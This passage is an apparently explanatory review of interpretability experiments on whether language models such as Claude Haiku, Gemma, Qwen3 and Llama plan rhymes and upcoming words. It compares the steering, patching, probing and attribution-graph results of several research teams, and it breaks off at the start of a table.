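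The researchers published cases where their method had worked. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the published cases, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does. They did not formally register their hypotheses in advance or make blinded comparisons. They call the case studies existence proofs, which is fair, because one well-tested couplet is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not to estimate how often it does so in ordinary use.

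Researchers analyzed few poems this way, partly because the work is slow. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, a description of how to train a CLT, pseudocode for the pruning and the code for a version of its graph viewer. These let readers inspect the features behind each box and dispute the labels. Readers could not repeat the interventions, because Anthropic kept Haiku's weights and the CLT private. Customers could prompt Haiku for couplets but could not examine its activations.

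Jacopin lists other gaps that make the study hard to check or repeat. The study gives no numerical steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and it presents many results in interactive figures instead of as numbers. The strengths matter because the best value varied by a factor of 25 across the models and transcoders that Jacopin tested. Baselines matter because "green" could become many times more likely and still be very unlikely. This criticism applies less to the 70 per cent result, which counts the words that Haiku actually wrote, but a count of the same endings without steering would have made that result easier to interpret.

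Even simple tests of Haiku's behaviour have since become harder to run. *Anthropic models*, a third-party list, marks Claude Haiku 3.5 as retired, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company regularly retires older models.

The method was easier for others to take up. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes one attempt to reproduce the technique. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations have presented further replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia. These projects can show whether attribution graphs work in other models, but only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku's couplet.

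## Repeating the rhyme experiments in open models

Anyone can run rhyme experiments like Anthropic's on open models, because their weights are public. Maar and colleagues ran the broadest set. In their funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, they objected that Anthropic had offered a single piece of evidence for a single prompt. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic also planted words in 25 other poems, but it explains why Maar and colleagues wanted a method cheap enough to run on many models. They used steering instead of a transcoder and spent 600 to 800 dollars on computing.

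### Steering 23 models at one token

The 23 models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most come in two versions, base and instruction-tuned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". Maar and colleagues used 85 lines per rhyme family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They steered the models between 20 pairs of rhyme families, and each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line.

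They added the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of families, they reported the layer and position where steering worked best. The results therefore show how well one-token steering can work, not how well it works at a typical layer.

In almost every model, steered lines ended in the target rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the first line. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in those models, the effect was slightly weaker than that of steering at the last word.

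The vectors carry a rhyme sound more reliably than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The test used one prompt, but it suggests that these models mostly represent a sound at the line break, whereas Haiku seems to represent a word.

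Gemma 2 9B also has a feature that resembles Haiku's. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much as a transcoder does. The feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the line break after the second line, when the model no longer needs a rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break, which fits the finding that steering at the line break failed in that model.

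### Removing the first line

A model could produce all these endings by improvising the last word, so Maar and colleagues needed a way to tell whether the rest of the line had prepared for it. They call their method regeneration:

1. A model continues a first line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick".
3. The same model completes "And stood for years, enduring every", with nothing to tell it that the line belongs to a couplet.
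4. They count how often the new word rhymes with "brick".

If the model had ignored the rhyme until the last word, the words before it should favour "-ick" no more than any other ending. The researchers set the chance level at the average frequency of the other rhyme families, and all the models scored above it. Lines written under steering also led back to the target rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one, so the steering had changed the words before the ending as well as the ending itself.

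The chance level does not account for subject matter. A first line ending in "night" often leads to a second line about stars or darkness, which may well end in "light" without any planning. Steering partly solves this problem because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. But the steering vector is an average over words such as "night" and "light", so it may represent their meaning as well as their sound. "Bathed in a golden", for example, could come from a representation of light as a subject. Steering with rhyming words with unrelated meanings would be a better test.

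Regeneration also doesn't show how early the preparation began. In one example, Gemma 2 9B ended a line with "in vain". A model that selected "vain" only when it was about to write "in" would pass the test, even though its preparation began just one word before the rhyme.

### "A", "an" and the missing keys

The question-answering experiment tests for planning over the same short distance. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". They computed a steering vector from 13 questions about each noun and tested it on other questions. Some of these were about one noun, and others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", suited either. Two examples in the prompt showed the models how to answer with an article and a noun.

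Steering models towards "whale" on a question about elephants made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent, and the same kind of shift occurred in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues count this as backward planning because the article comes before the noun. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other noun produced it far less often than asking about it directly did.

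The steering might have changed only the article, which then limited the choice of noun. The researchers examined a similar possibility in Gemma 3 27B with questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The model had to continue the answer "Now there", which it would normally do with "are 3". When they steered this question towards an answer of 1, the model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have carried some information about the number as well as the verb.

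Across the ten test questions with the answer 3, however, steering produced "is" in only 9.4 per cent of cases and "1" in 9.0 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction produced "are" in 52.8 per cent of cases but never "3". The vector usually seems to have carried singular or plural but not a particular answer. Maar and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

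To study how a plan affects the middle of a line, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at the line break in layer 27 and looked for points in the second line where the steering strongly changed the next word. They then ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads, L30H3 and L31H15, with their outputs from the steered run. The table shows the log odds of the steered continuation's first token relative to the original continuation's first token.

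| Original and steered continuation | Original | Steered | Two heads patched | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every trick" / "sun and rain" | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| "in vain" / "quite sick" | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| "where true joy will sing" / "bathed in golden light" | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| "day and the night" / "the ages they sing" | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

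The last column is

effect recovered = (patched − original) / (steered − original)

so the first row gives (4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60), or 0.89. In the fourth row, the heads recovered two-thirds of the effect, but the log odds stayed below zero, so the model still preferred its original wording.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They significantly affect the next word only at some points, usually near the end of the line, and MLPs in later layers turn the information they carry into particular words. The preparation that Maar and colleagues traced is therefore mostly short-range. Four couplets are too few to show that Gemma 2 9B always relies on these heads, and the heads contribute little when the model answers questions.

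### Probes and patches at the line break

Ma and Rui studied where the rhyme is stored as a model processes a couplet. They probed Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-70B and smaller models from the same families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and the researchers removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained probes on 1,000 of the completed couplets to predict the final word and tested the probes on the other 200.

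A couplet's final word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In general text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead had done no better than guesses based on word frequencies. Probes at the line break of a couplet did far better, so models don't simply store whatever comes eight tokens later. But ordinary text rarely contains a word like "fright" that narrows down a later one, so a probe could do better on couplets just by detecting the first line's rhyme.

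The researchers also compared how well a probe did at the line break and at the first token of the second line. It should do equally well at both if information about the rhyme is spread evenly over the text. In Gemma-3, the probe did better at the line break at every model size, with the gap rising from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage for the line break, but the largest model in each family did.

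For patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". The prompts also supply the first words of the second line, for example "and hoped that". The table shows how often the second line ended in the other prompt's rhyme when they patched all layers at one token. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
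|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B. The 7 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B is probably due to chance, since that model hardly ever produced the other rhyme even with the last word patched.

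Patching one layer at a time shows that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break inside Gemma-3-27B. Patches at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30, just as patches at the line break began to work. Patches at the line break had their largest effect at layer 33, where 63 per cent of lines took the other rhyme. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent, and the five pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Ma and Rui calculated the interval from differences between pairs because the twenty lines from the same pair are not independent.

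A further experiment repeated the comparison with steering, using new lines and ten rhyme schemes. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of cases across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no effect beyond chance in the other two large models. The difference between the models is therefore unlikely to depend on the original five couplets or the choice of method.

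### How the rhyme reaches the line break

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. In the top three, at least 95 per cent of the attention goes to that word. Patching any single head at the line break had no effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

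Those patches could also have carried changes from tokens other than the last word, so the researchers used path patching to exclude them. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activation taken from the "fear" run, and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then put those outputs into an otherwise normal "fright" run. This changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, compared with 63 per cent when they had replaced the line break's whole activation at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

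The 90 per cent figure is less precise than it sounds. It comes from the same five pairs, and its interval extends beyond 100 per cent. It is also the result of patching five heads, the number that worked best. Patching the top 15 heads gave an effect of only 32 per cent.

Patching the MLPs at the line break never changed the rhyme. This suggests that the model mainly copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break, with little further computation there. The heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B instead carry information onward into the second line. Nobody has traced both steps in the same model, so it is not known whether they belong to one circuit.

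An experiment on Gemma 3 27B helps address Ma and Rui's worry that a rhyme at the line break might matter only when an experimenter plants it there. Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the line's last word, the line break, or both. With both blocked, the model rhymed badly. With only the last word blocked, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well. Assuming that the line break itself could still attend to the last word, the model must have used a rhyme it had stored at the line break without an experimenter planting it. The model also did well with only the line break blocked, so it can use the rhyme information from either position.

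### Why an edit to the last word may only change the prompt

In a transformer that writes text, a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it:

activation at token i, layer k = F(activations at tokens 1 to i, layer k − 1)

The "fright" and "fear" prompts are identical up to their last word. If a researcher replaces the activation at "fright" with the one from "fear" in an early layer, every later layer at that token computes exactly what it would have computed for "fear". Later tokens then get almost only information about "fear" from that position. The patch in effect changes the word in the prompt, so the model should look for a different rhyme.

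Four of the five successful last-word patches that Ma and Rui give as examples were in layers 0 to 2, where this applies most directly. Their results from patching all layers at the last word therefore come close to measuring how well each model rhymes with the new word. That would explain why the results rise from 1 to 76 per cent with the size of the Qwen3 model.

A model that improvises would respond to such a patch in the same way, because near the end of the second line it could look back at the first line's last word and choose a rhyme for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes something similar in Qwen3-14B.

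Steering differs slightly, because a vector averaged over many words doesn't replace "sing" with any one word. Maar and colleagues also checked that they were not just swapping a shared piece of spelling, and found that most of their rhyming words are single tokens. But a vector that changes the apparent sound of the first line's ending still changes what the model has read. This explanation is most plausible in the lower layers, which is where their steering at the last word usually worked.

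Patches in late layers are harder to interpret. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the last word worked in every layer. In late layers, the activation at "fear" might contain possible endings such as "appear" as well as the sound of "fear". The patch replaces both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model has planned an ending.

A line break is a better place to test because it is the same token in both prompts, so any difference between the two activations there comes from what the network has computed or copied. A patch there could still change the final rhyme by changing a stored sound that the model uses only at the end. The regeneration test helps address this because it measures whether the words before the ending have changed to suit it. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break gave regeneration scores comparable to those from steering at the last word.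 These two models provide the best evidence of planning among the open models, since steering there affected both the ending and the words leading up to it.

### "Universal" planning and "only Gemma-3-27B"

The two papers appear to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" found in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma-3-27B causally relies on the rhyme information at the line break.

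Their measurements largely agree. Both teams could change the rhyme at the last word in most of the models they tested. They could also do so at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, but not in Qwen3-32B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 models, so Gemma 2 9B does not contradict their use of "only".

Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui about what counts as planning. For Maar and colleagues, a model plans if steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the second line prepares for the new rhyme, whichever token holds it. Ma and Rui look for models that move the rhyme to the line break, and they describe the others as conditioning on the rhyme word throughout. But their formal definition of a planning site covers any token where a patch redirects the rhyme, so it would include the last word of the first line in nearly all their models.

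Storing the rhyme at the line break is neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. A model could read the rhyme directly from the last word before the break, early enough to prepare the next line, or copy it to the break and not use it until the end of that line. The results of Ma and Rui therefore don't refute the claim that planning is universal. The main evidence for that claim is the regeneration test, which every model passed, but a model can pass it by starting to prepare only a word or two before the rhyme. Planning in this weak sense may well be universal among models of this size. Neither paper shows that small models choose a final word before they begin the line, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

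### Attempts with public circuit-tracing tools

These studies replaced Anthropic's method with simpler ones, but others have tried to repeat the method itself. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open models. By August, several groups had built their own versions and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to the joint post on that site.

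The post reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, but describes the mechanisms in small models as often less "exciting" than Haiku's. For example, a graph of Gemma 2 2B shows the model going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Researchers also found features that match rhyme sounds, though imperfectly. For a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine a feature for that rhyme with others for words ending in "-nt", "-en" or "-es". The post is good evidence that other groups can use the method, but it lists no case of a model planning a rhyme word at a line break, so it does not replicate the conclusion about poetry.

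*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported repeating the Haiku rhyme experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but in July 2026 Jacopin added a correction withdrawing the claim to have found the same planning site. Jacopin used public transcoders to suppress one rhyme and add another at each token in turn. As in the Haiku experiment, the intervention mattered at only one token, but here it was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word.

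The same paper reported that six simpler methods, including steering with average differences, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin steered just before the rhyme word, while Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

In the later stress test, Jacopin examined why that one token mattered. The test covered six public transcoders and four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 48 per cent. But randomly chosen features also affected their own words most at that token, though the effect was much smaller. One would therefore expect a single effective position even if the model improvises.

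Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, so the models had to write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, adding "around" at the line break made it the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. When the model always chose its most likely token, it wrote "Around the town, she went about", which still has the rhyme the poem called for. The intervention was strong enough to determine the next word but did not affect the ending.

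The transcoder might have missed the plan, so Jacopin also used patching, which doesn't need a transcoder. Two prompts for Gemma 2 2B differed only in the word that set the rhyme, and Jacopin replaced the line break's activation at every layer with the one from the other prompt. The line took the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so the model had stored something about the word there but didn't use it for the rhyme. The patching result agrees with the near-zero results for small models in Ma and Rui's study, and with Nainani and colleagues, who found no planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet.

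Jacopin also reran part of Maar and colleagues' study on three models and reports reproducing their main result in Llama 3.2 3B, where steering cut the share of rhyming lines from 60 to 30 per cent. This is weaker than the original result, because the old rhyme could be lost if steering merely disrupted the model, whereas Maar and colleagues showed that steering makes the line end in a new rhyme that the experimenter chose. The rerun also used a fixed layer about four-fifths of the way through the network, although steering at the last word usually works best in lower layers. Ma and Rui's steering experiment is the better replication, because they used new lines, measured the target rhyme and found the same difference between the two positions.

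Size may help explain why the Haiku result has not appeared in the smallest models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the line break matters in Gemma 2 9B and not in the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Jacopin leaves open what the smallest model is that would reproduce the complete result, including features for the planned word at the line break. Gemma 2 9B is an obvious candidate. Researchers could first patch its line break using the kind of prompt pairs that Ma and Rui used, then check whether the features there represent particular words or only their sound.

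## Stricter criteria and negative results in language models

Maar and colleagues disagreed with Ma and Rui about how common planning is, mainly because they defined it differently. Two other teams wrote stricter definitions and tested open models against them. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B as it wrote verse and code. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models of five sizes. Both teams found signs of planning in short, practical tasks and little or none in couplets.

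### Two criteria for a planning feature

Nainani and colleagues break the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders and apply two tests to a feature.

The first is future-token encoding. Each feature has a direction d, which the model adds to its activations when the feature is active. Multiplying d by the model's output table U shows which tokens the feature makes more likely:

token scores = U · d

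The feature passes if a token that the model will write later is among the highest-scoring tokens (the top ten in the published examples).

The other test is precursor influence. The researchers subtract the feature's direction at one early position,

new h = h − αd

and let the model write the rest again. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the future token must change, and the future token must disappear from the output.

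A feature that passes both tests counts as planning. A feature that encodes a future token but affects the output only immediately before that token counts as improvisation.

In Haiku's carrot couplet, whether the "rabbit" feature passes the tests depends on where they start. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The first word was still "His", so the feature would fail a test with "His" as the next token. It would pass three words later, where "like" became "a". Nainani and colleagues therefore need to test a line at every token, as they did for Gemma's version of the couplet.

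### The detection procedure

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens would require some 42 million tests. (The paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip.) Nainani and colleagues reduce the number in stages:

1. They find a small set of features that preserves at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction of the next token when they set all the others to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 features, counting each position separately.
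2. They keep only features that encode a token the model goes on to write, and group those that share a layer, a position and a future token. A group has about 50 features.
3. They suppress each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, they work backwards to the earliest position where suppression still removes the future token.
5. They test the remaining features just before the future token, to find cases of improvisation.

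Some cases are labeled "can't say" because the future token already appears earlier in the text, so the feature may only reflect what the model has read. In one program, suppressing features for the word "for" removed a later "for", but the code before that point already contained the word. Other cases get this label because the model writes nonsense. In another program, suppressing features for a minus sign produced line after line of stray quotation marks. The intervention could have removed the model's plan or simply broken the model.

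The researchers say their procedure preserves almost all genuine planning positions, but they had no set of known plans to check this against. Features outside the 60 per cent never reach the later stages.

### "A crunchy habit"

Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The procedure found no planning feature anywhere in this line.

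Nainani and colleagues then inspected the features behind the word "habit" by hand. Some responded to sounds such as "et", and others to wording that expresses compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last position, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model combined sound and theme at the end of the line. Habits are related to compulsion, so the model could have arrived at a rhyme with "grab it" without choosing one in advance.

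The test covers one completion of one couplet, so it is good evidence of how Gemma wrote this line but not of how often Gemma plans its rhymes.

### Sorting a list of tuples

The code tasks come from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with tests for each answer. In one of them, the model must sort pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark, which is the second item in each pair. It wrote

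```
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so x[1] is the second item. After "sorted(marks", the model had to choose between a comma, which lets it specify how to sort, and a closing bracket, which ends the command. Nainani and colleagues found a feature at the word "sorted" whose highest-scoring token was "1", eleven tokens before the model wrote it. The prompt contains no "1", so the model could not have copied it.

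When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model wrote a closing bracket and stopped. It left out the comma, the tokens after it and the "1", so the feature passed both tests. The program then sorts by subject name and fails the task. The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it plans to write "1".

The three changes are not fully independent, because closing the bracket ends the command and leaves no place for the sorting rule or the "1". A feature that only made a further instruction more likely would also pass the precursor influence test, so the evidence for a link to "1" in particular depends on the feature's token scores. A useful control would suppress unrelated features just as strongly and check whether the model still writes the comma, but the paper reports no such comparison.

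The criteria can evidently label something as planning when it isn't. In another published example, the model was asked to "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and it used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The procedure traced a plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find". At that point the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so the feature can't have held a plan for this formula, though later features may have. The paper's main text also gives the suppressed token as "2", while its appendix lists it as "1", which was already in the prompt.

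### Thirteen tasks with planning and eleven without

The researchers analysed 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled, so 13 tasks (22 per cent) is a minimum for planning under these criteria. They found no clear rule for when the model planned or improvised, and it sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next.

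They then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base model.

| Tasks | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The perfect scores in the middle column follow from the choice of tasks. If the base model's six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planning tasks is only about 1.3 per cent. But planning tasks may be harder, in which case the base model would fail more of them whether or not it plans.

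Two failures suggest that the base model does plan, but badly. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the right one. On a problem that required sorting digits, it had features for "max" instead of "sort" and never sorted them. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it rests on a few cases.

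### What Hanna and Ameisen require

For Hanna and Ameisen, planning requires one representation to cause the model both to write a future word and to lead up to it with words that suit it. They call this definition "stringent" in the abstract of an earlier version, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*. It is stricter in one respect than the definition of Nainani and colleagues, whose precursor influence criterion requires the words in between to change but not to suit the future word.

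Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence because decoding can mislead. They tested this on a result from Dong and colleagues, whose probes could predict which animal a model would put in a story. Hanna and Ameisen's own probes also predicted the animal quite well in some models. They then copied the activations at the end of one prompt, at every layer, into another prompt that led to a different animal. The story switched to the first prompt's animal in less than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the animal stayed the same. The activations that the probes used therefore had little effect on the choice. The model still had access to the earlier part of its original prompt, so the animal may have depended on information there.

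### "An accountant"

For their main tests, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant".

| Task | Sentences | How often models chose the rarer form correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B to over 80% at 14B |
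| "is" or "are" | 360 | Mostly wrong at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, always right from 8B |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | 411 | Better in larger models, but never above 60% |

The rarer forms, "an", "is" and "la", are the informative ones, because a model that always writes "a" would get 77 per cent of the first task right without planning.

Small models could work out the later word, but they didn't use it to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb in the second task, these models still did the subtraction correctly and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

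Hanna and Ameisen made attribution graphs with transcoders to find out how the larger models succeed. In the 14B model, the words "financial records" have already activated features for accountants and accounting by the word "is". These features activate others that promote "an", and the model writes "an accountant".

Two interventions support this account. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the model had got right. Multiplying them by five in sentences it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that need "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

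Much of the planning features' effect passes through intermediate features. When the researchers changed the planning features but froze all the others, so that only direct effects remained, the effects were much weaker. The full effect therefore can't be explained by the simpler account, in which the "accountant" feature directly makes "an" more likely because the two words often occur together.

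The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single expression that spans several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left". Their reply is convincing for the verb task, but it doesn't rule out the possibility for the article task.

The results in other languages are mixed. In Spanish, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Across ten Chinese sentences, replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in larger models.

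All of this planning covers one or two words. These results are the clearest evidence of backward planning in Qwen3, but a model could plan this way without preparing a whole line.

### Couplets in Qwen3

Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, and the two papers use similar methods. The team was therefore well placed to detect planning in Qwen3 if it planned its rhymes as Haiku did.

The researchers collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels were enough. They traced its rhyme words back through attribution graphs and found the following mechanism in the larger models:

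1. At the end of the first line, features for its sound become active. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", these are features for the vowel and for the final "d".
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. Near the end of that line, other features detect that it is about to finish. They direct attention back to the end of the first line.
4. Attention brings the sound features forward, and the model writes a rhyme, in this case "laid".

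When the researchers boosted the features that detect the approaching end of a line, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens early. When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time.

To test for forward planning, researchers replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so the features affect a word written much later. But this could also occur if the models stored the sound and looked it up only when they had to produce a rhyme.

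The test for backward planning compares two second lines, one the model wrote normally and one it wrote under steering towards a new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word of each and had the model fill it in, again under steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing the steered line, it should have done better with that line, but it did equally well with both. When it filled in the last word of the steered line without steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

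The words in the middle of the line did change, however, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than random variation would explain. Under Nainani and colleagues' criteria, the changed words and lost rhyme might have been enough to count as planning. But Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the new words suited the new rhyme, and mostly they didn't.

Maar and colleagues reported backward planning in Qwen3 models too, using a similar test. Their result may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the two tests treated the first line differently. Maar and colleagues removed it, so only the words of the second line could suggest an ending. Hanna and Ameisen left it in place, where its rhyme, or the steering, could easily outweigh a slight preference in the later words. Hanna and Ameisen's test is therefore less sensitive to weak preparation than the regeneration test.

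### Planned words in prose

Some of the couplet graphs for the larger models contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". These features were rare, so Hanna and Ameisen tested them by steering. They gave models the openings of simple children's stories and multiplied the features for one word by three, five or seven.

In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". Steering the model towards "night" changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases, the model wrote a phrase that leads up to the word instead of just inserting it.

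Outputs that contained the chosen word, made sense and had a context adapted to it became more common with model size, but were only about 10 per cent of the total even in the 14B model. The researchers judged by hand whether the context had been adapted, using 100 examples per model, and this judgement is somewhat subjective. They suggest that the features promote short phrases ending in the word, but describe their uncertainty as rather high.

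### What a null result can mean

A search for planning may find nothing because the model does not plan, because the tools failed to detect a plan, because the model is too small, or because the definition excludes what the model does.

Any study that depends on a dictionary of features may well miss some. Nainani and colleagues used autoencoders trained only on the outputs of MLP layers, and on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. Hanna and Ameisen found features that represent sounds using a rule that they say misses many of them. Even with Anthropic's much larger dictionary, planned words were found in only about half of Haiku's poems.

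Jacopin avoided the problem by patching the whole activation at the line break of the base Gemma 2 2B, which almost never changed the rhyme. The model rhymed in only 357 of 1,260 lines without patching, so even a perfect transfer of the plan might have changed the rhyme in only 28 per cent of lines. The experiment could detect a change in 1.4 per cent of lines, a twentieth of that figure, so the null result is strong, but it applies only to the line break. Nainani and colleagues searched every position but could find only plans that their dictionary contained. Both studies could therefore have missed a plan stored away from the line break in a form that the dictionary doesn't capture.

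Model size explains some of the results. On the agreement tasks, larger models succeed where smaller ones in the same family fail, and the 4B and 8B models already have some of the right features. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because the model has to prepare for each kind of word differently. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage it. If the model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect training on text the model wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning, to encourage planning more. But none of their transcoder experiments used models with more than 14 billion parameters, so the idea that larger Qwen3 models would plan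 whole lines is a guess.

The definition matters most for rhymes, because future-token encoding requires a particular word. A model that had chosen a rhyme sound but not yet a word such as "habit" or "rabbit" would fail the test. Maar and colleagues found that even Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B seem to store mostly sounds. Such a model has some information about how the line will end, but this counts as a plan only if the model uses it to choose the words in between.

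Nobody has measured how often these procedures would find a real plan, so it would help to run them on a model already known to plan. An earlier version of Jacopin's paper concluded that small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin claimed only that the experiments had "not recovered" a plan, which is a sensible standard for wording negative results until the procedures have been tested.

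### Improvisation and the carrot couplet

The forum post *anticipation in llms* describes how a model could rhyme by improvising, without foresight. In poetry, a line that follows one ending in "true" tends to contain words that often come before "you". Once the model has written a few of these words, "you" becomes a likely ending. Correlations in the training text lead the line to its rhyme, much as in the breadcrumbs explanation. In the carrot couplet, carrots suggest hunger and animals, a starving animal might well be a rabbit, and "rabbit" happens to rhyme.

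| Observation | Model | Does improvisation explain it? |
|---|---|---|
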